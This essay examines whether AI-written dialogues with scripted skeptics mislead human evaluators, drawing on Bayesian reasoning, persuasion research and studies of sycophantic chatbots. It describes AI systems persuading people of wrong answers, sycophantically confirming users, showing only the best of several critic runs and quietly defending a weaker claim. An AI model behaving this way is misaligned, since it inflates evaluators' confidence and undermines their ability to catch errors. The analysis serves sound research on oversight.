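# Do AI-written dialogues with simulated critics mislead human evaluators?

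## What a simulated critic is, and what surviving one can show

People who present an argument often write the other side's part as well. Plato did, and textbook writers and advertisers do it routinely. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) will also do it on request, presenting its answer as a conversation between an explainer and a doubter. The doubter raises objections, the explainer responds to them, and by the end the doubter is usually persuaded. The reader may be an *evaluator*, a person who must decide whether a claim or a piece of work is right. Experiments on readers can partly answer whether these dialogues mislead evaluators. The answer also depends on how much evidence the doubter's defeat provides, which a short calculation can settle.

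Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether replacing the town's street lamps with LEDs would save money. The system answers yes, with a dialogue between a skeptic and a defender of the switch. The skeptic objects that LED lamps cost more to buy. The defender replies that they use half the power, which at a normal price per unit repays the extra cost in six years. The skeptic then objects that cold winters will ruin the lamps, the defender replies that LEDs cope well with cold, and the skeptic concedes. The arithmetic in the first reply is correct and the second reply is true. But the skeptic never mentions that the town pays a flat yearly fee for electricity, however much power the lamps draw. The new lamps would therefore save nothing.

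This skeptic is a *simulated critic*, an objecting voice that comes from the same person or model as the argument it objects to. An *independent critic* is a separate person or model that chooses its own objections and has a reason to find real faults. One example would be a councillor who disliked the scheme and searched the town's contracts for evidence against it. A second copy of the model, instructed to attack the first copy's answer, falls in between. It is separate and chooses its own objections, but whether it has a reason to find real faults depends on how its developers trained and prompted it.

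The English philosopher John Stuart Mill drew the same contrast in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that it is not enough for a student to hear opposing arguments from his own teachers, along with their refutations: "He must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them". Mill worried that the opposing arguments would not get a fair hearing. The street-lamp example adds the worry that when a badly represented opponent loses, the audience may think the claim has passed a test.

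### Fictive dialogue

The computer scientist Paul Piwek calls conversations of this kind *fictive dialogues*. *Presenting Arguments as Fictive Dialogue* (Piwek, 2008) defines a fictive dialogue as a script or performance that gives the impression of two or more people talking to each other. The only real message goes from the author to the audience. Piwek wanted computers to generate such dialogues, partly because of an experiment in which overhearing a dialogue led students to ask twice as many deep questions in a later lesson on another topic.

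Piwek examined five fictive dialogues by well-known authors, and the most lopsided was Plato's *Meno*. In it Socrates maintains that all learning is the recollection of knowledge one already has. He demonstrates this by taking a slave boy through a geometry problem, insisting that he only asks questions and teaches the boy nothing. Piwek found that 63% of the boy's turns are one word long, another 21% are two words long, and none has more than six. In 73% of his turns the boy affirms something Socrates has just put to him ("certainly, Socrates"), and in only 25% does he answer a genuine question such as "how much?". Yet at the end Socrates asks Meno whether the boy's answers didn't all come "out of his own head", and Meno agrees.

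The counts make the boy's dependence easy to see, but they are not a test of independence. Plato would still have written the boy's answers if they had been long and inventive. Another of the five dialogues, *Holes* (1970) by the philosophers David and Stephanie Lewis, is far more even. Its two speakers, Argle and Bargle, argue over whether holes exist. Both get room to make their case, and neither clearly wins, but the Lewises wrote both parts. A skilled writer or a capable model can give a simulated critic plenty to say without making it independent.

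In Mark Twain's *What Is Man?* (1906), an Old Man claims that nobody can change an opinion just by reflecting on it, and invites a Young Man to try. After a quarter of an hour, the Young Man reports that he has failed. His failure is not evidence for the claim, since Twain decided the outcome, but the scene is still useful because readers can try the experiment on themselves.

Commercial software now produces fictive dialogue in bulk. Google's NotebookLM, renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*), turns a user's documents into a podcast-like conversation between two synthetic hosts. It started with one format, the friendly "Deep Dive". In September 2025 Google added others, including Critique and Debate (Çelebi, 2025, *NotebookLM adds brief, critique, debate audio formats*). According to Google's help page *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini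 Notebook*, the hosts of a Critique give a constructive evaluation of something like an essay or a design document, and those of a Debate hold a formal back-and-forth on the topic. The same page describes the recordings as "an objective reflection" of the user's sources.

In a Critique of a user's own essay, the objections come from a different source than the essay, whereas in a Debate one system supplies both sides. *AI-generated podcasts* (Rettberg, 2025), a media scholar's analysis of the Deep Dive format, shows how little may separate the two voices. The hosts swapped the jobs of explaining and asking more or less at random, had almost exactly equal speaking time across 20 recordings, and kept murmuring "right" and "exactly" over each other. A transcription service that usually tells human speakers apart could not separate them. Rettberg did not study Critique or Debate, whose hosts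 may well disagree more, but that disagreement would also be scripted. Listeners can, however, use an interactive mode to break in with their own questions, which readers of Plato cannot do.

### Agreeing, feeling certain and being right

Saying that a dialogue "misleads" an evaluator could mean that she comes to agree with a claim, that she becomes more certain of her view, whatever it is (what psychologists call *attitude certainty*), or that her judgments become less accurate. These outcomes can change independently, so measuring one of them in an experiment is a poor way to estimate the others. A dialogue does no harm if it persuades everyone of true claims, but it could do harm without changing anyone's mind if it makes people more certain of answers that are wrong half the time.

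*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their judgments that are correct. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of many statements, about 80% of those statements are true. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured all three outcomes in the same people. It involved no simulated critic, only an AI system arguing for an answer in ordinary conversation, but it shows that people can be persuaded and become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the study, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with a definite right answer, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the fifth, the model always argued against the student's answer,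 so it was arguing for the correct answer about half the time. Students agreed with the model in 79% of cases, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers estimated would switch by chance. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is wider than these figures suggest, because the researchers' formula for chance switching treats zero confidence as a coin toss. On that scale, 76% confidence means an 88% chance of being right, and the students went from about 10 points too confident to about 41 points too confident. Part of the rise comes from the design, since the last question was always one the student had been especially unsure about. Still, a researcher who recorded only accuracy would have seen almost no change.

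Whether the model was right also made little difference to the students. They agreed with 82% of the false answers it defended and 76% of the true ones, a difference well within chance. Before the final question, some students had seen the model be wrong four times out of four, with the correct answer shown after each conversation. They rated it as frequently wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the final question. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers in later experiments, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and one that was always right 38%. Evaluators of AI output usually don't have the correct answers either, which is why their judgment is needed.

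### When a critic's failure is evidence

Suppose an evaluator learns that a critic tried to refute a claim and failed. How much this should raise her confidence in the claim depends on how often the critic would have failed if the claim had been false.

Two numbers describe the critic. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that the critic raises a decisive objection when the claim is false. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the critic raises a seemingly decisive objection when the claim is true. A true claim therefore survives with probability 1 − f, and a false one with probability 1 − d. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly survival favours the claim:

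likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after the exchange. The table starts from even odds, a probability of 50%.

| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and able | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Independent but weak | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 51% |
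| Scripted to lose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Suppose the able critic tests a hundred claims, fifty true and fifty false, and rejects five of the true ones and forty of the false ones. Of the 55 claims that survive, 45 are true, or 82%. The scripted critic always concedes, so all hundred claims survive and only half of them are true. An evaluator who mistakes the scripted critic for the able one will give each claim an 82% chance of being true when she should give it 50%, so she will be 32 points too confident. If she approves every claim she thinks is probably true, she will approve all fifty false claims, instead of the ten that would have survived the able critic.

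The ratio depends on how much more often the critic objects to false claims than to true ones. A critic who objects to both equally often, however fiercely, is no more useful than the scripted one. The weak critic in the table is honest and independent, but surviving its objections changes the probability by only one point. Strong conclusions need very good critics, because even a critic who never objected to a true claim would have to object to about 95% of false ones to raise a claim's probability from 50% to 95%.

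A simulated critic can have a detection rate above zero. An author may write the skeptic's part in good faith, search hard for objections, and abandon the claim on finding one that has no answer. The skeptic's concession would then be some evidence for the claim, because if the claim were false, the author would sometimes have written a different dialogue or none at all. But the evaluator sees only the finished dialogue, where a concession that followed an honest search can read identically to one the author settled on in advance.

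An evaluator might think it equally likely that the exchange involved the able critic and that the author scripted it. The claim then has a 0.95 probability of surviving if it is true and 0.60 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.6, so her confidence should rise from 50% to 61%. A 50% suspicion of scripting therefore removes about two thirds of the boost she would get if she were sure the able critic was involved.

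Using a real critic does not solve the problem if the author controls which exchanges the evaluator sees. Suppose an author puts each claim to the able critic up to five times and shows only a run in which the critic failed. If the runs are independent, a true claim will almost certainly survive at least one of them, and a false claim will do so 67% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4.5 to about 1.5, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 60%, even though every word in the transcript is genuine. An AI system that can generate five exchanges as easily as one could realistically make this mistake without intending to deceive.

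The answers given to the critic can be judged separately from the critic's failure. In the street-lamp dialogue, the council can check the six-year figure against the price of lamps and power, and the figure's accuracy doesn't depend on who asked about cost. A good answer to a doubt the reader really has is useful, whether it appears in a dialogue or in an ordinary message that states opposing arguments and refutes them. But the answers give the council no assurance about objections nobody raised. For that, someone would have had to look for those objections, and in a simulated dialogue the search is only as thorough as the author makes it.

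### How readers treat evidence that someone has selected

The calculation shows what an evaluator should conclude. People may not reason this way in practice, but there is some evidence that they can when they are shown the facts about the source.

In *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, Bhui and Gershman (2020) argue that the force of a message depends on how its audience thinks it came about. In one of their experiments, 852 participants imagined shopping for earbuds on a large retail site and rated, from −100 to +100, how reviews of three, four or five stars would change their inclination to buy. They answered again after learning that the retailer also made the earbuds. Each additional star raised the rating by about 29 points at first, and by 8.5 points less once participants knew the retailer was the manufacturer. Suspicion that the reviews were fake also rose more steeply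 with the number of stars after they learned this, and the participants whose suspicion grew most discounted the top rating most. This is roughly what the likelihood ratio requires, because a glowing review that would have appeared whatever the quality of the earbuds is weak evidence that they are good.

A retailer that hosts reviews of its own product is in a similar position to an author who writes his own skeptic. But the participants were told in one sentence about the conflict of interest, and shoppers already know that fake reviews exist. A reader of a well-made dialogue gets no such warning, and the form suggests two parties. Bhui and Gershman also describe an inference that works in the author's favour. Faint praise counts against its subject, because an informed source with something better to say would have said it. Readers can apply the same logic to a skeptic who concedes after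 two objections and conclude that there was no third, but that inference is sound only if the critic wanted to win.

What happens when readers get the source wrong is the subject of Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The paper treats it as a problem of sampling. A user forms a hypothesis h\* from some initial data d₀ and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased source would reply with an example drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with an example d₁ drawn from the user's own hypothesis. If the user takes d₁ for a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule, then, averaging over the hypotheses she might have proposed and the examples she might have received,

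E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, a population of such users ends up believing what it believed before and learns nothing. But each user grows steadily surer of her own guess, because she keeps receiving examples that fit it. Her only mistake is a false assumption about where the evidence came from. She can make it even if her logic is sound and she has no wish to be right. An evaluator who takes a scripted critic for an able one makes the same mistake.

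Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot supplied further examples, and participants restated their guess and their confidence. When the chatbot had no special instructions, confidence rose by 5.4 points and 5.9% of participants found the rule. When it supplied even numbers from a random list, confidence fell by 56.8 points and 29.5% found the rule. The people given better evidence were therefore five times as likely to be right, but much less confident. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final rating, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, but the difference is too large for dropout to explain much of it.

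In another group in the experiment, the chatbot acted as a critic with real counterexamples. It was told to produce examples that broke the participant's guess but obeyed the true rule. These participants' confidence fell by 20.6 points, whereas confidence rose by 9.5 points in a group whose chatbot was told to confirm each guess. The effect on accuracy was less clear, since 14.1% of the challenged group found the rule, against 8.4% of the confirmed group, a difference that could be chance. Real opposition evidently reduced overconfidence more reliably than it helped participants find the right answer.

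*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation whether it helps to restrict a chatbot to true statements or to warn the user that it might be sycophantic. A simulated user who reasons perfectly talked for 100 rounds with a chatbot that sometimes picked whichever reply most supported the opinion she had just voiced. The researchers counted how often she reached 99% confidence in something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to tell. The warning helped much more, but the risk stayed above that of an impartial chatbot over much of the range of sycophancy rates tested. With the warning in place, the truthful chatbot misled her more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective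 truths are harder to detect. If this carries over to written dialogues, the more worrying simulated critic is one who raises genuine objections and receives accurate answers, since readers can see through a foolish one.

Chandra and colleagues compare their result to what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. An author who shows only the best of five exchanges can raise the approval rate in the same way. An evaluator who knows about this practice can correctly give each surviving claim a 60% chance of being true. If she approves every claim that is more likely true than false, she will approve 34 out of fifty false claims, even though she is perfectly calibrated. She would have approved ten after a single honest run of the same critic.

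## Messages that raise and answer objections

Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared messages that mention opposing arguments with messages that leave them out. The experiments mostly used ordinary prose, but the writer of such a message, like the writer of a fictive dialogue, chooses both the objections and the answers. A *one-sided message* gives only the case for its conclusion. A *refutational two-sided message* also states opposing arguments and answers them, while a *nonrefutational* one states them without answering them. The street-lamp dialogue was refutational because the defender answered each of the skeptic's objections. A leaflet would be nonrefutational if it recommended the lamps and mentioned their higher price but didn't address whether the savings would cover it.

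In 1949, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues published one of the first comparisons of one-sided messages with two-sided messages, which also present opposing arguments. They studied American soldiers during the war against Japan. The one-sided message worked better on soldiers who already agreed with its position, and the two-sided message worked better on those who initially disagreed. Two-sided messages therefore seemed better for a doubtful audience, and evaluators are supposed to be doubtful.

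### Effects on agreement

Communication researchers Mike Allen and Daniel O'Keefe later pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically. Allen published his in 1991, and O'Keefe published a larger one in 1999. O'Keefe's covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's popular summary, *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. The result was less simple than that title suggests. Across all 107 studies, two-sided messages were about as persuasive as one-sided ones. A difference appeared only when O'Keefe separated the messages that answered the opposing arguments from those that merely mentioned them.

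O'Keefe expressed the differences as correlations, where zero means that the two versions were equally persuasive. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones by an average of about 0.08 across 42 studies, while nonrefutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones by about 0.05 across the other 65. Allen had found the same ordering, and he and his colleagues had also tested it directly in 1990, using 17 different messages. An experiment with a single pair of texts can't separate the effect of answering objections from the quirks of those texts, so consistent results across 17 messages are better evidence than a result from a large sample of people who all read the same one.

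These effects are small. If one person reads the refutational version and another reads the one-sided version, a correlation of 0.08 means that the first will be more persuaded about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that advantage may have little to do with fairness or balance. Answering an objection adds an argument for the conclusion, so the refutational version usually makes a longer and better case.

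Refutation also made the source of a message seem more credible. O'Keefe found that an advertisement which admits a drawback without answering it gains credibility but persuades about as well as one that admits nothing. This is probably because people expect advertisers to hide drawbacks, so an admission makes the advertiser look honest, which roughly offsets the harm the drawback does to the product. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising was more favourable, finding gains in attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy as well as in credibility. Refutation still helps in advertising when the drawback is important or when readers have strongly mixed feelings. In the second case, the marketing researcher Cornelis found that answering the objection undid the damage the mixed feelings had done to attitudes and intentions.

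It's unclear which pattern an AI system's answer should follow. Readers who see the system as a salesman for its own answer may be impressed by any admission, while those who see it as a neutral adviser don't start with such low expectations. In either case, an author who wants agreement does best to include only the objections he can answer, which makes a simulated critic's defeat uninformative.

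### How dependable the advantage is

A small average advantage could still be worth having if it appeared consistently. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, tested this by reviewing 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. For each choice, they calculated the average advantage of the better option and a *95% prediction interval*, the range in which the effect of the next similar study should fall. Across the 30 choices, the median advantage was a correlation of about 0.10. The prediction intervals typically included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average would sometimes be worse.

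A prediction interval gives the plausible range for the effect in the next study and is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which gives the plausible range for the average effect. Suppose the average advantage of refutational messages is 0.08 and the true effect varies across topics and audiences with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 42 studies of about 190 people each, the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.12, entirely above zero. The prediction interval would run from about −0.12 to 0.28, and about one time in five the effect would favour the one-sided message. The spread here is invented, but O'Keefe and Hoeken repeatedly found dependable averages with individual effects that were hard to predict.

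Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken specified several conditions, such as a hostile audience or a health topic, the average effects stayed small and the intervals still typically ran from negative to positive. They excluded Eisend's meta-analysis because it counted several measurements from the same participants as separate results, so its more favorable findings on advertising deserve some caution.

O'Keefe and Hoeken compare one version of a message with another, and they warn against reading their figures as evidence that messages don't persuade, since both versions may be highly effective. GPT-4.5 won students over in 79% of the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, without any simulated critic, and an answered objection could add very little to that. This evidence should reduce the worry that AI systems will use scripted skeptics to win far more agreement than they could get otherwise.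 But O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed only effects on beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, not effects on certainty.

### Certainty without extra information

Rucker, Petty and Briñol (2008) ran five experiments, reported in *What's in a frame anyway?*, to test whether an appearance of balance makes people more certain. To isolate that effect, they kept the information the same and changed only the appearance. *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009), a Kellogg Insight article from Derek Rucker's business school, traces the experiments to his observation that some shopping sites, such as Epinions, sorted each customer's review into pros and cons, while others, such as Amazon, printed it as plain text.

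In several of the experiments, people read a description of a product, such as a cordless telephone, a bicycle, a toothpaste, a portable DVD player or a pain reliever. One group read a version that made it clear someone had considered both the good and the bad, and another group read the same facts without that signal. Both groups then rated how much they liked the product and how certain they were that their attitude was correct. The groups liked the products equally, but the people who read the two-sided version were more certain and, in one experiment, more willing to buy.

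The proposed explanation is that readers trust their own opinion more when they believe they aren't missing information. Someone reading praise of a bicycle may suspect that the writer left out its faults. If the writer appears to have looked for faults, readers lose this suspicion and feel that they know more about the bicycle. This happens even if the writer lists only a few trivial faults, or none, because readers infer that there are few others. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on attitude certainty, reports that in an experiment on a mountain bike, readers' sense of having complete information statistically accounted for the difference in certainty.

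A newsletter from the usability consultancy Human Factors International adds that both groups remembered about the same number of good and bad details, so the frame did not work by making the drawbacks more memorable. It also reports a weaker effect among people who knew the subject well, perhaps because they were already confident. An evaluator who consults an AI system about something outside her expertise belongs to the more susceptible group. The newsletter says the one-sided readers saw only positive information, which would make the result much easier to explain, but Rucker and colleagues specify that the substance did not differ.

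This is the most worrying finding on two-sided messages for the use of simulated critics. Readers are right to draw the inference when the writer has looked for faults and would report them. In the experiments, the only evidence of a search was a sentence or a page layout. A simulated skeptic looks like stronger evidence because the reader seems to watch the search happen, but an AI system can write one without having searched for faults. After reading the street-lamp dialogue, the town council might like the scheme no more than it did after the first paragraph, yet be much surer that nobody would find a problem with it.

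Other experiments in the same review support the idea that people are more certain when the information they have seems complete. In one, researchers prompted some participants to think about particular features of a bicycle, then gave everyone a description that left out one of those features. The people who had thought about the missing feature were less certain of their attitudes. Without a prompt, people often don't notice that anything is missing. An easy precaution would therefore be to have evaluators list what they need to know before they read the answer. A council that had listed "how the town pays for electricity" would have seen that neither the skeptic nor the defender mentioned it.

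The review also cites Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), who found that people grew more confident as they received more information, even when it did not make their judgments more accurate. A long exchange with a skeptic could raise evaluators' confidence just by being long.

Other findings suggest that considering more than one side can lower certainty. People were less certain of their attitude to a department store when they read both good and bad things about it than when they read only good or only bad things. People who think of several possible answers to a question are less confident than those who think of one. An objection can therefore lower certainty by showing that the evidence conflicts, or raise it by suggesting that the evidence is complete. Answering the objection removes the conflict but leaves the impression of completeness. If both effects occur when people read a dialogue,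 they should be most certain when the skeptic objects and then concedes, and less certain when the explanation leaves the disagreement unresolved.

Readers can also look for objections themselves. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes a 2004 experiment by Rucker and Petty in which an advertisement persuaded people who had tried hard to think of its negative aspects. They became more certain of their new attitude than people who had thought only of its positive aspects. They treated their failure to find a fault as evidence that there was none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often they would notice a real fault. Someone who knows little about lamps or electricity tariffs will fail to refute most false claims about them, so she learns almost nothing about a claim by failing to refute it. An evaluator who reads a dialogue critically and finds nothing wrong may count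 both her own failed search and the skeptic's as evidence that there is no fault.

The review reports that attitudes people hold with certainty last longer, resist challenges better and guide behaviour more. People who are more certain also usually think less about new information. An evaluator who feels certain could sign off without the extra check that would have exposed the error.

### Surviving an attack that looks strong

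Other experiments study people who defend an opinion they already hold. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported in 2002 that people can become more certain of an opinion after it is attacked. They asked participants to argue against a message that contradicted their views. In the first experiment, everyone read the same message, but some believed its arguments were strong and others believed they were weak. In the second, the arguments actually differed in strength. Hardly anyone changed their mind, but only those who believed they had withstood a strong attack became more certain of their original opinion.

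People became more certain of their views only when they noticed that they had resisted the message. In later experiments by the same researchers, certainty rose when the message came from an expert source but not when the source had little expertise, and mainly when people were thinking carefully. People who feel they only just managed to resist a message may end up less certain.

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) shows that a small manipulation is enough to produce the difference. In its first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare read the same three arguments against it: that recipients spend most of the money on necessities, that drug use is no more of a problem among them than among other people, and that such laws discriminate by social class. The researchers told half the students that these were the strongest reasons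 against testing and told the other half that they were the weakest. The students then wrote down up to four thoughts. A computer appeared to analyse these but gave every student nine out of ten, either for refuting the message or for supporting their own initial opinion.

Among students who believed they had refuted the message, average certainty was higher when the arguments were labelled "strongest" (7.0 on a nine-point scale) than when they were labelled "weakest" (6.12). Neither their attitudes to drug testing nor the thoughts they had written differed reliably between the two labels. Among students who believed they had supported their own opinion, the label made no difference to certainty, with averages of 6.53 and 6.66. A second experiment, with 287 participants and another topic, produced the same effect on certainty and a similar pattern in participants' intentions to act on their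 opinion.

The first experiment does not establish whether the "strongest" label raised certainty or the "weakest" label lowered it, because the researchers did not measure certainty beforehand. The students who had supported their own opinion ended up about halfway between the other two groups, which hints that both happened. The labels only partly fooled people, raising the average rating of the arguments' persuasiveness by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale. This modest change went with a larger change in certainty, among people whose only evidence that they had beaten the attack was a made-up score.

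### A prediction about simulated critics

Together with the calculation in the previous section, these results suggest that a critic who looks strong but is weak will inflate certainty more than one who is plainly weak. None of the experiments above tested this inference. How much a critic's defeat should count depends on how often the critic catches false claims, but the students' certainty depended on how strong the attack seemed. An author can make the attack seem stronger without making the critic any better at catching false claims, by giving the critic a professor's title, technical vocabulary and a combative tone.

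An evaluator who sees that a critic is weak will rightly change her mind very little when the critic fails. If she mistakes the weak critic in the earlier table for the able one, she will be about 30 points too confident.

This result may not carry over to dialogues. Tormala and Petty's participants defended their own opinions with their own arguments, and they became more certain only when they thought they had resisted persuasion. Someone reading a dialogue may have no opinion yet, and the defender does the arguing, so the reader may not feel that she has resisted anything. But the students in the 2023 experiment did not need to argue well, because they believed a computer's assessment of their arguments. The shoppers in the experiments by Rucker and colleagues grew more certain without refuting anything themselves, because somebody else had weighed the drawbacks. I expect the effect on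 readers of a dialogue to be smaller, but not zero.

Researchers could use a simple experiment to test directly whether the way a dialogue introduces a skeptic's objections affects how certain readers are. They could give every reader the same dialogue, but tell half that the objections were the strongest experts had found and the other half that they were common misunderstandings, then compare the two groups' certainty. If they used equal numbers of true and false claims, they could also see whether the first group accepted more of the false ones. A critic who is too obviously weak might even make the author less persuasive, and experiments on straw men can help to assess this possibility.

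### Inoculation

An answered objection can also affect how people respond to later objections. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared this effect to vaccination. In his theory of *inoculation*, people who read a weak attack on a belief, together with its refutation, realise that the belief is open to attack and become readier to defend it.

McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, reasoning that people have had no practice defending them. In a typical experiment, participants received a defence of such a belief and, some time later, an attack on it. The defence was either *supportive*, offering only reasons for the belief, or *refutational*, stating arguments against it and answering them. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) reports that supportive arguments alone had done little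 in earlier studies to make beliefs resistant to attack, and looks for more effective ways to use them. The refutational defence gave much more protection. In related work with Demetrios Papageorgis, McGuire found that it also protected the belief against arguments the defence had never mentioned.

The same effect could occur in the street lamp example. Suppose that a week after the council reads the dialogue, a councillor points out that the town pays a flat fee for its electricity. The dialogue doesn't answer this objection, but the other councillors have seen two objections fail and may be more likely to assume that this one fails too. A simulated critic could therefore make a later, independent critic less persuasive. McGuire's participants were defending beliefs they had held for years, so the resistance to new objections may well be weaker for a conclusion that someone has only just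 read.

The procedure doesn't depend on the belief being true. One of the unquestioned beliefs McGuire used was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. The defence would have helped participants resist good arguments against yearly X-rays as well as bad ones.

### Messages with a known right answer

Researchers rarely varied whether the message was true. Their topics were mostly policies and products, on which people can reasonably differ, and they measured how much readers changed their views or how sure they felt. These experiments can show that a message influenced readers, but not whether it misled them. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* sets aside the question of overconfidence for this reason. Someone can be overconfident that smoking has no effect on cancer, because that is false, but it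 is much less clear what it would mean to be overconfident in enjoying smoking.

Three recent experiments with 1,124 German supporters of homeopathy come closer to measuring accuracy, because the evidence shows that homeopathy works no better than a placebo. Participants read about this scientific consensus and about individual studies that had seemed to favour homeopathy. The third experiment, with 516 people, compared four versions of this two-sided message with a message that described only the consensus. The consensus-only group had the largest share of people who stopped believing in homeopathy, and the share was significantly smaller for three of the two-sided versions. The fourth presented the favourable studies first and asked readers to rate how trustworthy research on homeopathy was before they learned about the consensus. Its results did not differ reliably from those of the consensus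 alone, perhaps because people who had just called the research trustworthy found it awkward to dismiss its overall conclusion.

The two-sided versions answered the favourable studies only by pointing to the evidence as a whole, without explaining what was wrong with those studies. The result therefore fits the older finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive. In this case the message was true, so the fuller and more candid account of the evidence left more people with a false belief than the one-sided account did. No group read a polished message in favour of homeopathy that raised the scientific consensus and appeared to refute it, so the experiments do not show how many people such a message would have misled.

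## Experiments on misrepresented opponents

An author who writes both sides of an argument can make one side lose by giving it a bad case. Argumentation theorists have named several ways of doing this, and researchers have tested the best known, the straw man, on readers. Their experiments give some idea of how often people notice that a speaker has misrepresented an opponent and how they react when they do.

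### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A *straw man* is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to attack than the real one. In 2006, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that an arguer can get the same result without distorting anything, by answering only the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments. Philosophers now call this a *weak man*. In 2011, Aikin and John Casey added the *hollow man*, an invented position that nobody holds.

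Suppose a residents' association has written to the council about the LED street lamps. It mainly wants warmer-coloured lamps outside bedrooms, because harsh white light keeps people awake. It also mentions glare for older drivers and the look of new lamp posts in the market square. The council asks an AI system for a dialogue in which a skeptic speaks for the scheme's opponents.

If the system writes a straw man, the skeptic might say that the council must keep the old lamps because nobody can sleep near an LED. The defender replies that people in thousands of towns sleep near them. If it writes a weak man, the skeptic quotes the association's letter word for word, but only the sentence about lamp posts, and the defender replies that the old posts will stay. If it writes a hollow man, the skeptic says that some people think LEDs make drinking water unsafe, which nobody in the town has suggested,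 and the defender explains that LEDs don't.

The defender is right every time, so what the council has learned about lamps is true, but it has also wrongly concluded that the opponents had no better objections. In ordinary conversation, someone who answers a single objection implies that it was the best one available. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) say that all three tactics misrepresent "the dialogical lay of the land". The tactics also lower the critic's detection rate, because the defender never faces the objection that might have exposed a false claim.

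The weak man is probably the hardest to detect. A councillor who looked up the skeptic's quotation would find it word for word in the letter. She would have to read the whole letter to see what the dialogue left out.

Weak opponents can also be useful. Aikin and Casey point out that logic textbooks are full of arguments few sensible people would make, because students spot errors more easily in simple cases. They also imagine a conversation about gay marriage where someone cites a blogger's argument that, if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. Dismissing this argument is harmless as long as nobody treats it as the other side's best. They say the tactics become fallacies when an arguer uses them to end the discussion too early or to make opponents look incompetent. By this standard, an invented skeptic does no harm if the reader knows that it represents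 no real person and that other objections may exist. A skeptic who concedes at the end of a dialogue suggests instead that real critics have been answered and no objections remain.

### The iron man

An arguer can also distort a position by improving it, which Aikin and Casey call an *iron man*. In one of their examples, congressman Eric Cantor's side denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly objected that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That claim is more defensible, but it was not the one in dispute, and it made the interviewer's objection look like a mistake.

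An AI system could do the same for its user. Suppose the council writes in a draft report that LED lamps never need replacing, and asks the system to test that sentence against a skeptic. The defender argues only that LEDs last several times as long as the old lamps, which is a weaker claim, and the skeptic concedes. The word "never" stays in the report, and a councillor who reads the dialogue may believe it has survived criticism.

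An iron man can help if the author is open about the change. Aikin and Casey describe a teacher who restates a student's clumsy point in a stronger form, which shows the student how to improve it. The council would benefit in the same way if the system said that it could defend only the weaker sentence and suggested correcting the report.

### Who is fooled

Theorists usually assume that a straw man fools an audience, not the person whose view it distorts, because that person knows what she said. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, agrees that this is typical. She notes that the reply itself may contain no errors, and that the fault appears only when someone compares the distorted version with the original. The target can usually do this from memory and protest.

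A fictional dialogue has no real opponent to protest if the defender answers a distorted objection, and the author can have the skeptic accept the answer. This concession seems to confirm both that the answer was good and that it addressed the right objection, but only a real opponent could confirm the second point.

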